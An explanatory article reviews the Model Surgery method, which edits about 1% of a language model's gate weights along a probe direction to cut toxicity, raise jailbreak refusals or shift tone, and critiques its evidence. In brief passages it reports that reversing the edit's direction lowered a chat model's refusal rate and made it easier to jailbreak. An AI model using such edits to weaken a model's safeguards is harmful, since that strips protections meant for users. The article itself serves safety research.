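# Model Surgery: changing a language model's behavior by editing a few weights along a probe direction

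## What the method is for and which weights it changes

Model Surgery is a method for changing how a large language model behaves by adding one learned direction to about 1% of its weights. Wang, Yue and colleagues reported in *Model Surgery* (2024) that the edit cut the measured toxicity of LLaMA2-7B from 51.4% to 5.17% on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that models tend to continue offensively. LLaMA2-7B has about 7 billion weights, and Meta released it for download in 2023.

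Huanqian Wang and Yang Yue contributed equally as first authors. Their co-authors are Rui Lu, Jingxin Shi, Andrew Zhao, Shenzhi Wang, Shiji Song and Gao Huang, and the group is from Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University. Wang and colleagues posted "Model Surgery" on the preprint server arXiv on 11 July 2024 and revised it on 11 February 2025. They published it in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference in Albuquerque.

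Model Surgery changes a language model's behavior by editing some of its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and then keeps fixed. It computes a direction (a list of 4,096 numbers) from labeled examples of a behavior, finds rows of weights that point roughly the opposite way, and adds the direction to them. The edited model has the same size and runs at the same speed as the original. A steering vector is also a direction, but an operator adds it to the model's internal state every time the model runs. Fact-editing methods such as ROME also change weights, but they do so to change single pieces of knowledge.

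### What retraining costs

Developers usually change a model's behavior by training it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on examples of the behavior they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer.

Both methods need gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. To compute them, the computer runs each batch of text forward through the model, measures the error, and then works backward through the layers. For a 7-billion-weight model, this means computing billions of values at every step and using extra memory to hold intermediate results for the backward pass. Wang and colleagues point out that RLHF also needs a second copy of the model as a reference and often a separate reward model. Their method only runs the large model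 forward and trains only a small classifier.

The saving is real but easy to overstate, because many practitioners fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices. The paper's appendix also uses LoRA for its fine-tuning curves. LoRA still needs the backward pass, but it does not need to store and update a slope for each of the 7 billion weights.

The second complaint about retraining is that it can make a model worse at other tasks, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the score on a general test suite before safety training minus the score after it. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B to respond more positively to gloomy prompts, its average score on four general tests (school mathematics, multi-step reasoning, academic knowledge and multilingual question answering)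 fell from 35.9 to 20.4, a tax of 15.5 points. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 6.10 to 18.71.

But the loss of usefulness from fine-tuning varies. When the same group fine-tuned the chat version of the model to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse), the average score fell only from 38.5 to 37.4. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes that the trade-off depends on how developers train and test, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. So the evidence that Model Surgery preserves usefulness better than fine-tuning comes from comparisons with particular fine-tuning runs. A developer who has better data, or who mixes general text into the training, might lose much less.

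### The hidden state and the running sum

LLaMA2-7B looks up each token (a word or piece of a word) in a table to get a list of 4,096 numbers. The list then passes through 32 layers, each of which changes it a little. The list at any given layer is called the token's hidden state.

Each layer has two working parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token on its own. Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each computes a list of 4,096 numbers and adds it on:

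hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the hidden state at any layer as the token's starting list of numbers plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. This running sum is usually called the residual stream. After the last layer of LLaMA2-7B, it contains the starting list and 64 additions, two from each layer.

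If one MLP starts adding something different, the difference stays in the sum, and every later layer receives it unless another part cancels it. Because the parts communicate by adding lists of numbers, we can think of the hidden state as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and of each addition as a push in some direction. Barez and colleagues note that nothing in the architecture gives the individual coordinates a special role. A property of the text can lie along any direction, so looking for a single "toxicity number" among the 4,096 would probably fail, and a probe is needed to find the direction.

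### The gated MLP and its neurons

The weights that Model Surgery changes sit inside the MLPs. LLaMA2-7B uses a gated MLP, which computes

down(SiLU(gate·x) × (up·x))

Here x is the token's hidden state after attention, rescaled to a standard size. Gate, up and down are three weight matrices, called projections. The gate and up projections each have 11,008 rows of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying one of these matrices by x means taking the dot product of each row with x, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The dot product is large and positive when the row and x point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

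SiLU is the function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero. For example, it maps 3 to 2.86 and −3 to −0.14.

A neuron is one of the 11,008 channels in this computation. It has one row of the gate projection, the matching row of the up projection, and one column of the down projection. Its activation is the SiLU of the dot product between its gate row and the input, multiplied by the dot product between its up row and the input. The neuron adds its down-projection column, scaled by this activation, to the residual stream. A neuron fires when its activation is far from zero, so that its column makes a noticeable contribution.

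Suppose the up dot product is 2. If the gate dot product is 3, the activation is about 5.7; if it is −3, the activation is only about −0.3. The gate row therefore determines how much the up dot product is scaled for each input, and adding a vector to that row changes which inputs produce a large activation.

The direction of the neuron's push also depends on the up row. If the up dot product is −2 instead of 2, the same open gate gives an activation of −5.7, and the neuron pushes the hidden state in the reverse direction. Wang and colleagues explain their method with the simpler formula for an older MLP that has only two matrices and no up projection, although the models they edit have all three. A strongly firing neuron always pushes the same way in the older design, but in LLaMA2-7B, opening the gate makes the push stronger without determining its direction.

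It would also be wrong to assume that each edited row belongs to a "toxicity neuron", because many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues describe. Researchers disagree about how much of a problem this is. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed as an alternative to neurons. Model Surgery doesn't depend on the answer, because it chooses rows by the direction they point in and not by what individual neurons mean.

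### What a probe finds

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the text has some property. It computes a score by taking the dot product of the hidden state and a weight vector w of the same length. A high score means "yes" and a low score means "no". The score depends only on the hidden state's position along w, so if the probe classifies texts well, the two classes must differ along one direction in the space of hidden states, and w estimates that direction.

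Wang and colleagues took the idea from earlier work showing that language models linearly encode whether factual statements are true. They guessed that models encode toxicity and other behaviors in a similar way. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each text and trained a "behavior probe" for each of three behaviors.

| Behavior | Labeled text | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on test data |
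|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Jigsaw, a collection of online comments | 91.36% | 89.75% |
| Jailbreak responses | Refusals and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts | 100% | 96.00% |
| Negative sentiment | GoEmotions, a collection of comments labeled by emotion | 83.43% | 83.10% |

The test accuracies are the ones to quote. The paper's text puts the toxicity probe above 90%, which is true only of the training data. For jailbreaks, the 96% accuracy on unseen responses is much better evidence than the perfect training score, because the dataset has 500 responses and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random.

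The accuracy figure for toxicity is harder to interpret. The paper doesn't report the mix of labels, and if nine comments in ten are harmless, a classifier that always answers "harmless" scores 90%. Labeling errors, on the other hand, lower a good probe's score. Wang and colleagues found plainly abusive comments in Jigsaw labeled "non-toxic", and a probe that classifies them as toxic is marked wrong.

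Still, the results fit the linear representation hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a concept can correspond to a direction in the model's internal space. The hidden state's position along that direction would then show how strongly the concept is present, and moving the state along it would change what the model does. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

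### Predicting a behavior is not causing it

The probe accuracies support only the first half of that hypothesis, that information about toxicity is present in the hidden state. They do not show that the model uses this information when it writes. For instance, a toxicity probe could rely on swearing or on an aggrieved tone that often accompanies abuse, and pushing the model away from those would not affect politely worded hatred.

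Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, called the disconnect between a probe and the model it reads a main limitation of probing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that probes can succeed on hidden states with no causal connection to the output, so researchers should treat a probe's result as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the model.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a range of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models. The range ran from a direction tuned to tell the two classes apart to the mean difference, which points from the average hidden state of one class to the average of the other. In every model, the direction that steered best was different from the one that detected the concept best, and it was closer to the mean difference. The statistical reason is that a good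 detector gives less weight to dimensions in which texts of the same class vary a lot, because those are noisy, but the model may rely on them.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found much the same across 50 concepts and four models. A push along the mean difference had 26.4% more capacity to move the model's output than an equally long push along a trained probe, though probe directions still had 37.6% more capacity than random ones. When they restricted a probe's training to directions that the rest of the model responds to, median steering performance rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%.

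Both pairs of researchers changed the model's hidden states while it ran, not its weights, so their figures apply to Model Surgery only by analogy. The figures suggest that a probe's direction is a reasonable first guess at what to add, but probably not the best one. Wang and colleagues say they have not explored the principles underlying their method. However, the edit is an intervention, so testing the edited model also tests whether the direction has any effect.

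### How much of the model changes

LLaMA2-7B has 352,256 gate rows, 11,008 in each of its 32 layers. Wang and colleagues edit 16,384 of them, or 4.7%. Each row holds 4,096 weights, so the edit changes about 67 million weights, roughly 1% of the model. It leaves the attention weights, the up and down projections, and the other 95% of the gate rows unchanged.

The edit adds less new information than 67 million independent weight changes would, because every selected row receives the same 4,096 numbers, multiplied by the same edit strength. A direction, a strength and a list of row positions describe the whole change. They would fit in a file of under 100 kilobytes, while the model takes up about 13 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight.

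Although the edit changes only 1% of the weights, every token the model reads or writes passes through all 32 MLPs, and so through every edited row, whether the text contains insults or arithmetic. How much the edit disturbs ordinary text depends on how those rows respond to that text.

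## Making the edit: train the probe, select the rows, add the direction

To make the edit, a developer needs a model whose weights are open and a set of texts labeled for one behavior.

For toxicity, Wang and colleagues also tested variants that each change one part of the method. They scored most variants on RealToxicityPrompts and on ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection that includes implicit hate speech. Lower scores are better. The full method lowers LLaMA2-7B's score from 51.4 to 5.17 on RealToxicityPrompts and by a smaller amount, from 79.1 to 39.9, on ToxiGen.

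### Training the probe

The developer runs each text through the model, up to 100 tokens of it, and averages its hidden states at one layer. From this average, x̄, the probe computes

P(label | x̄) = softmax(W·x̄)

W has one row of 4,096 numbers for each of the two labels, so W·x̄ gives two scores. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of both. If the toxic score is 1 and the non-toxic score is 0, the probability of "toxic" is e/(e + 1), or 73%. Training adjusts W to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gives the correct label.

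Wang and colleagues call the non-toxic row W_p and the toxic row W_n, but their formula for the edit contains only "W". This W is the toxic row, since they describe it as the average direction of the hidden state while the model produces the unwanted behavior. In an earlier version of the paper, they also made a chat model easier to jailbreak by replacing W_n with W_p, so the ordinary edit must use W_n. The command in the repository's readme is consistent with this, because it loads the probe through an option named "toxic_path". From here on, w means W_n.

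Subtracting W_p would do nearly the same thing. With two labels, each training step changes the probe's two rows by equal and opposite amounts, so one row is the negative of the other, apart from their starting values.

Wang and colleagues trained the paper's probe using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 16 texts, and 9 epochs (passes through the data). In the readme, they give the same learning rate but batches of 32 and 20 epochs, and they warn that the code may not reproduce the original results.

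Neither the Model Surgery paper nor its readme states whether w is rescaled to length 1 before it is added. Doubling the length of w has the same effect as doubling the edit strength. Longer training tends to lengthen a linear classifier's weight vector, so the same strength could give a stronger edit with a 20-epoch probe than with a 9-epoch one. A developer who repeats the method would do better to rescale w and choose the strength by testing than to copy the published number.

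The probe also needs a layer to take its hidden states from. Wang and colleagues use the last one, layer 32, but layer 16 works about as well against toxicity:

| Probe layer | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | General test average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2 | 74.5 | 28.8 | 6.85 |
| 16 | 4.59 | 41.1 | 33.2 | 6.50 |
| 31 | 5.09 | 40.8 | 34.4 | 7.26 |
| 32 | 5.17 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 6.53 |

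Only layer 1 is clearly a bad choice, presumably because one layer of processing is too little for the hidden state to represent toxicity beyond the level of individual words.

### Selecting the rows

The second step compares w with every gate row v in the model, using cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = (v·w) / (length of v × length of w)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues take the 16,384 rows with the most negative values, an average of 512 per layer.

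Ideally, each row would be compared with the typical input to its own layer's MLP on toxic text. Because that input differs by layer and by token, Model Surgery uses the probe direction w for every row instead. The paper's justification is that each layer only adds to the running sum, so hidden states at different depths should stay roughly aligned. But w also differs in kind from a typical input. The average toxic hidden state includes whatever toxic and harmless texts have in common, which doesn't help a classifier tell them apart.

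The selected rows are also much less "opposite" to w than the description suggests. The cosines in the paper's appendix histogram range only from about −0.06 to 0.06, and a cosine of −0.06 means an angle of 93 degrees, so the selected rows are almost perpendicular to w and point slightly away from it. Wang and colleagues point out that the selected rows' cosines differ from those of random vectors, but this would be true of any selection from the bottom of a ranking. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosines of random vectors have a standard deviation of 1/64, so the lowest 4.7% of them would fall below about −0.026.

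Model Surgery chose the gate projection empirically. Editing other matrices gave RealToxicityPrompts scores of 26.0 for the down projection, 38.3 for the up projection, and 30.0 to 52.5 for the four attention matrices. The gate edit raised perplexity from 6.10 to 6.53. Two of the attention edits raised it slightly less but left toxicity at 42.2 and 52.5.

### Adding the direction

The edit to each selected row is

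v ← v + αw

where α is the edit strength. For any input x, the row's dot product changes from v·x to v·x + α(w·x). The change is the same for every selected row that receives x, and it depends only on how far x lies along the toxic direction.

Adding the toxic direction w to gate rows can make a model less toxic because a gate row controls when a neuron fires, while the down-projection column holds what the neuron adds to the hidden state. Neurons whose gate rows point away from w should be mostly silent on toxic input. After the edit they fire on it, and Wang and colleagues expect their outputs to move the hidden state away from the region where toxic text continues.

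For example, in two dimensions, let w = (1, 0), so that the first coordinate measures toxicity. With α = 1, adding αw to the gate row (−0.8, 0.6) gives (0.2, 0.6).

| Input | Gate dot product, before → after | SiLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text (2, 1) | −1.0 → 1.0 | −0.27 → 0.73 |
| Maths question (0, 2) | 1.2 → 1.2 | 0.92 → 0.92 |
| Friendly text (−2, 1) | 2.2 → 0.2 | 1.98 → 0.11 |

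The toxic input now opens the gate, and the maths question is unaffected because it has no component along w. The neuron used to fire strongly on the friendly text and now hardly does, a side effect that the explanation above leaves out. The example is exaggerated, since this row has a cosine of −0.8 with w and no real row comes close.

Wang and colleagues set α to 1.08 for toxicity and to 1 for jailbreaks and sentiment. The earlier version of the paper uses 1.15 for toxicity, with 8 epochs of probe training. They show the effect of α through sample continuations, not scores. In most of these, the text barely changes at α = 0.2 and is clearly different by 0.7 or 0.8. One prompt includes a request to "be polite" and stops just before a vulgar word. The model still writes the word at α = 0.5, but at 0.8 it writes "your business plan" instead.

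Negative values of α should make the model more toxic, but on one prompt α = −1, −2 and −3 all gave the original continuation, and only −4 added more insults. This may be because the gate is already closed on toxic input, so closing it further does little. In the toy neuron, α = −1 lowers the dot product on toxic input from −1.0 to −3.0, but the SiLU output only moves from −0.27 to −0.14.

### The missing up projection

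The argument so far shows that more neurons fire on toxic input, but not that these neurons push the hidden state away from toxicity. Wang and colleagues reason from the formula for an MLP without an up projection and never check what the selected neurons add to the hidden state.

Suppose that on the toxic input the toy neuron's up dot product is 1, and that its down-projection column has a component of −0.5 along w. Before the edit, the neuron adds −0.27 × 1 × −0.5 = 0.13 along the toxic direction. Afterwards it adds 0.73 × 1 × −0.5 = −0.37, which pushes away from toxicity as intended. If instead the up dot product is −1, or the column's component is 0.5, the contribution goes from −0.13 to 0.37, and the same edit pushes toward toxicity. The selection step treats all these neurons the same way because they have the same gate row.

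There is little reason to expect that a gate row leaning away from toxicity usually comes with a column that does too. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the weight vectors of neurons in 12 models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found that a neuron's gate row is typically close to perpendicular to its column. A slightly negative gate can also still affect the output. In OLMo-7B, they found a neuron whose small negative gate values reinforce a word that is already a candidate for the model's next prediction.

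In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) checked what neurons add in order to explain how direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, reduces toxicity. They sorted MLP neurons by whether their columns point toward or away from a toxicity probe's direction. Among the neurons that helped reduce toxicity, DPO had lowered the activations of those pointing toward the probe's direction and raised the activations of those pointing away. They then imitated this pattern by adjusting activations directly, without training the language model. In one setting, Mistral-7B's toxicity score fell from 0.507 to 0.125, compared with 0.191 after DPO, although a measure of text quality also fell somewhat.

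A developer could add a similar check to the selection step by running toxic text through the model, multiplying each neuron's average up dot product by its column's component along w, and keeping only the rows where the result is negative. Opening those gates should, on average, push away from toxicity. The check needs only forward passes, so the method would keep its main advantage over retraining.

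### Which parts of the edit matter

The remaining comparisons test the choice of direction and rows.

| Variant | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 51.4 | 79.1 |
| Full method | 5.17 | 39.9 |
| Random direction, selected rows | 41.2 | 76.9 |
| Probe direction, random rows | 15.0 | 74.5 |
| Probe direction subtracted from the most similar rows | 34.8 | 79.9 |
| Second quarter of the layers left unedited | 23.1 | 76.4 |

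The direction clearly matters, but adding a random one still lowers the RealToxicityPrompts score by 10 points, over a fifth of the full method's reduction. Wang and colleagues describe the random direction as having little effect, which is fair for ToxiGen but less so here. Some of the main reported improvement may therefore come from changing these rows at all, whatever the direction.

Adding w to randomly chosen rows achieves 79% of the full reduction on RealToxicityPrompts but only 12% on ToxiGen. Testing only on RealToxicityPrompts would therefore understate the importance of row selection, since almost the whole effect on ToxiGen depends on it.

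Wang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that activating random rows moves the hidden state less. But the edit adds the same α(w·x) to the dot product of any row, and SiLU increases more when the gate is not already closed. In the toy example, raising the dot product by 2 increases SiLU by 1.0 for a row starting at −1 and by 1.76 for a row starting at 0. By this arithmetic, the activations of random rows should increase at least as much as those of the selected rows. If the selected rows do better, the likely reason is what their neurons add to the hidden state, which the selection step doesn't take into account.

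Subtracting w from the rows most similar to it gives a slightly worse ToxiGen result than making no edit. If the simple account were complete, this subtraction should help, because it closes the gates that toxic text opens. Yang and colleagues gave the neurons pointing most strongly toward toxicity the activations they have after DPO, but this reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. These results suggest that toxicity is not confined to a few neurons that a developer can switch off.

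The last variant, which spares a quarter of the layers, loses nearly all of the gain on ToxiGen, so the edit must depend heavily on the early-middle part of the network. Gerstner and Schütze found that in Llama-3.2-3B, their main example, up to half of the neurons in this part write back a direction that they detect. Most of these neurons have an up row and a column that point in similar directions. When the gate opens, such a neuron amplifies whatever its up row detects, which could be toxic or harmless, so it is not obvious why opening more of these gates should make a model less hateful.

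### Evidence that the push goes the right way

Wang and colleagues ran several checks that partly fill the gap. In one, they held the toxicity probe fixed and trained all of the language model's weights to increase the probe's loss, which moves hidden states away from the toxic direction. Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 51.4 to 19.3, which is good evidence that the direction has a causal effect and is not just a marker of toxic text. But the ToxiGen score only fell to 74.8. Both results are very close to those for random rows, which suggests that movement along w accounts for much of the gain on RealToxicityPrompts, while the gain on ToxiGen also depends on something else.

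Model Surgery also reports the probe's loss on labeled comments before and after the edit. The loss rose from 0.259 to 0.365 on toxic comments and fell from 0.243 to 0.214 on non-toxic ones. The edited model's hidden states therefore moved toward the non-toxic side, so the selected neurons push in that direction on balance, even if some of them do not. The shift is modest. Converted from loss to probability, the probe's typical confidence that a toxic comment is toxic fell from 77% to 69%. The low starting loss on toxic comments also suggests that the probe does not simply label nearly everything harmless, because such a probe would do badly on them.

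Wang and colleagues compared the probe directions with average hidden states for prompts from general tests, including school mathematics, to explain why other abilities survive. They found them almost orthogonal, so the edit should have little effect on such prompts, as with the maths question in the toy example. Near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence, because the selected rows are also nearly orthogonal to w and the method depends on their slight tilt. The plots of gate activations are more direct evidence. They show that many more gates open on toxic prompts after the edit, while the distribution for mathematical prompts stays about the same.

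These checks support the direction of the effect without explaining it neuron by neuron.

### One direction for several kinds of toxicity

Even a well-understood edit would be limited by its probe. "Toxic" covers insults, threats, obscenity and hatred of particular groups, and the probe represents them all with a single direction. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) tested whether a single direction misses some kinds of toxicity. Using the Jigsaw data, they trained a separate direction for each of four categories and a fifth for other toxic comments. As GPT-2 generated text, they subtracted from its final hidden state whichever direction best matched the context. The table shows the toxicity of the continuations for each kind of prompt.

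| Kind of prompt | No intervention | One direction | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Identity-based hate | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |

The single direction reduced toxicity by almost half for obscenity but by only a third for identity-based hate. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which contain 8,449 obscene comments but only 1,405 identity attacks and 478 threats. That can't be the whole explanation, because insults are also common in the data and separate directions helped with those too. When they looked up the words closest to the single direction, they found swear words.

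Model Surgery's toxicity probe is also trained on Jigsaw data and uses a single direction, so it may have the same bias. That would fit the random-row edit's weak results on ToxiGen. But the full method's ToxiGen score of 39.9 shows that an edit along one direction can reduce implicit hate if it is applied to the right rows.

Separate directions would be harder to use in a weight edit. Cho and colleagues choose a direction for each token and don't intervene when none matches the context. When they always intervened, toxicity rose from 0.089 to 0.145 and perplexity from 18.8 to 21.9. Edited weights are always present, so they can also change the model's response to harmless input, as with the friendly text in the toy example. A developer could make one edit per category, but would need to test each category separately, because a failure on a rare category can go unnoticed in an overall toxicity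 score.

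## What the edit changed in tests, and how far to trust the results

Wang and colleagues tested edits meant to make a model less toxic, make it refuse more jailbreak prompts, or make it respond more positively to gloomy text. They scored the edited models on the target behavior and on general tests to see what else the edits had changed.

| Test | What the model does | Better score |
|---|---|---|
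| RealToxicityPrompts | Continues sentence openings, from a subset chosen to be especially difficult | Lower |
| ToxiGen | Adds a line to a list of hostile statements about a group, such as women or Chinese people | Lower |
| Jailbreak test | Responds to harmful requests disguised as games, role-play or simulations | More refusals |
| Attitude test | Continues gloomy first-person text, and ChatGPT judges the tone | More positive |
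| GSM8K | Solves school mathematics problems | Higher |
| BBH | Solves multi-step reasoning problems | Higher |
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | Higher |
| TyDi QA | Answers questions in several languages | Higher |
| WikiText | Predicts Wikipedia text, scored by perplexity | Lower |

The tests use automatic classifiers, not people, to label continuations as toxic or non-toxic. The general average in the tables below is the mean of GSM8K, BBH, MMLU and TyDi QA.

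### Detoxifying LLaMA2-7B

| Method | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 |
| Model Surgery | 5.17 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| DPO | 8.50 | 68.7 | 35.6 |
| Contrastive decoding | 14.6 | 73.5 | 35.6 |
| Feature subtraction | 15.9 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Task vector | 17.3 | 73.1 | 31.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.4 | 86.7 | 22.9 |
| Safe activation | 38.9 | 71.9 | 34.2 |

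Feature subtraction removes a toxicity direction from the last hidden state whenever the model runs. Contrastive decoding and safe activation also intervene while the model runs. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original ones.

Model Surgery has the lowest toxicity on both tests, but it beats DPO by only three points on RealToxicityPrompts, and DPO keeps slightly more general ability. These results don't support the claim that training always reduces a model's general ability more than editing does. The gap is much larger on ToxiGen, where Model Surgery lowers toxicity by 39 points and DPO by 10. Feature subtraction comes closest to Model Surgery on that test, but it lowers general ability by 14 points. After Model Surgery, the ToxiGen score is still about 40, so a developer shouldn't describe the edited model as non-toxic.

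The edit raises perplexity to 6.53, compared with 6.16 for contrastive decoding, 7.69 for the task vector, 7.76 for feature subtraction and 10.5 for supervised fine-tuning.

The one-point fall in the general average is uneven across tests. TyDi QA loses 2.5 points and BBH 1.3, while GSM8K loses 0.2 and MMLU doesn't change. The average hidden states for TyDi QA and BBH also align more closely with the toxicity probe direction. Wang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.07 for both, compared with 0.02 for GSM8K. Three tests are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer could compute these cosines before editing to decide which abilities to check first.

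Supervised fine-tuning performs so badly partly because of its data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on the Jigsaw comments labeled "non-toxic", and they blame mislabeled comments for the rise in the ToxiGen score. The probe learned a useful direction from the same noisy labels, which counts in its favor. A classifier can tolerate some wrong labels because it is fitted to what separates the two classes overall, whereas fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every comment in the set. But developers would normally fine-tune on carefully written replies, and this comparison is weak evidence of how well that would work, so DPO is the more informative training baseline.

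### Refusals and tone

To test resistance to jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues edited LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate rose from 64.6% to 77.4%, while the general average fell from 38.5 to 37.5 and perplexity rose from 7.98 to 8.10. The improvement is useful, but the edited model still did not refuse 22.6% of the jailbreak prompts, so the edit could only be one safeguard among several. Reversing the edit's direction lowered the refusal rate to 49.5%, so the method can also be used to weaken a model's safeguards.

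The attitude edit raised the share of positive replies from 36.4% to 54.8%. The positive share must include neutral replies, because the unedited model's 36.4% positive and 63.7% negative replies add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

The choice of prompts also makes the result harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues left out many prompts to which the unedited model had given a neutral reply. An edit that merely scrambled the model's replies would turn some of the remaining replies neutral, and the score would count these as improvements. But scrambling alone should make negative replies rarer whichever direction the edit takes, and an edit in the opposite direction raised their share from 63.7% to 77.6%. The direction therefore does seem to control tone.

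A task vector did nearly as well as Model Surgery on this task. It produced 52.0% positive replies, compared with 54.8% for Model Surgery. Its general average was 33.5 compared with 34.0, and its perplexity was 6.74 compared with 6.75. For tone, the main reason to prefer the weight edit would be that it avoids the fine-tuning run a task vector needs.

### Two edits in one model

Developers often want to change more than one behavior. Wang and colleagues detoxified LLaMA2-7B, trained a sentiment probe on the edited model, and used that probe to make the model more negative.

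| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Negative replies | General average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 51.4 | 79.1 | 63.7% | 35.9 | 6.10 |
| After the toxicity edit | 5.17 | 39.9 | 65.3% | 34.9 | 6.53 |
| After both edits | 5.42 | 37.4 | 74.2% | 33.2 | 7.14 |

The second edit leaves the first one's effect almost intact, even though gloomier text might have become more hostile. It raises the share of negative replies by 9 points, compared with 14 when the sentiment edit is made alone to the original model. Perplexity rises with each edit. The experiment covers only one pair of behaviors in one order, so it doesn't show how many edits a model can take.

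### Other models

Wang and colleagues repeated the toxicity edit on three more models. Each cell gives the score before and after.

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | General average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA-7B | 48.2 → 10.9 | 83.5 → 43.6 | 33.1 → 32.9 | 7.51 → 8.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 7.67 | 83.1 → 32.5 | 53.7 → 53.2 | 5.83 → 6.02 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 43.5 → 11.8 | 84.2 → 67.7 | 59.8 → 58.6 | 3.68 → 4.04 |

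Mistral-7B provides the best evidence that the method works outside the LLaMA2 family, because a different company trained it. Its ToxiGen score fell by 61%, more than LLaMA2-7B's did. CodeLLaMA provides weaker evidence because Meta made it by training LLaMA2 further on code.

In LLaMA2-70B, the only large model in the paper, the edit lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score by 73% but the ToxiGen score by only 20%. The random-row edit of LLaMA2-7B gave a similar pattern, so row selection may have worked less well in the larger model. One possible cause is that the edit changed too small a share of the rows. LLaMA2-70B has about 2.3 million gate rows, so editing 16,384 of them, as in the 7B model, would change only 0.7% of the rows instead of 4.7%. The 7B results may not carry over to large models, so anyone editing one will probably need to retune the number of rows and the edit strength.

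### How much time the edit saves

Model Surgery reports in its text that the method is 4.8 times faster than fine-tuning. But its table of running times lists 6.9 hours for fine-tuning and 0.5 hours for the method, a difference of about 14 times. The hours are better to quote because a reader can at least see what they compare.

With either factor, the method saves a matter of hours for a model of this size. A developer who also has to find a good value of α will need more than half an hour, because testing each value requires generating and scoring a new set of responses. The method would be more useful to someone who makes many different edits, or whose hardware can run a model but not train it.

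### When a low toxicity score means empty text

A toxicity classifier gives a good score to any text that isn't toxic, even nonsense. If an edit leaves 5 of 100 continuations toxic and turns another 20 into nonsense, the reported toxicity is 5%, but the model has failed on 25 prompts.

A few of the edited model's sample continuations are harmless but make little sense. After a list of hostile statements about transgender people, it writes that they are "a part of the very thing they are a part of". After a list about Chinese people, it writes a suggestion to get in the car and be in China in 10 minutes. Most of the other samples are readable, and none of them collapses into endless repetition at full edit strength. On one obscene prompt, the unedited model repeats a swear word over and over, and the edited model does not.

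The low perplexity was measured on Wikipedia text, and the general tests use ordinary questions, so neither shows whether the edited model stays coherent on toxic prompts. The edit has its largest effect on toxic input, so any loss of coherence would probably be worst there, but Wang and colleagues report only toxicity scores for those prompts. To detect such a loss, they would also need to measure the quality of the model's continuations.

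Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, found that the problem can be severe for other weight edits. They tested DINM and FT-M, which both take a few gradient steps to train selected weights toward a safe reply. The tests covered six models with 7 to 8 billion weights and used 50 harmful requests, each combined with a jailbreak prompt. One program judged whether each response was safe, and another flagged extreme repetition, such as a response that only repeated the word "car".

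When Dong and colleagues edited models with DINM, unsafe responses almost disappeared in most of them, but the responses of Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B were almost entirely repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe responses without noticeable degeneration, and it too became repetitive when edited with FT-M instead. Larger learning rates and more editing steps generally produced fewer unsafe responses but more repetitive ones. The researchers call the result "pseudo-detoxification" and recommend counting unsafe and repetitive responses together as failures.

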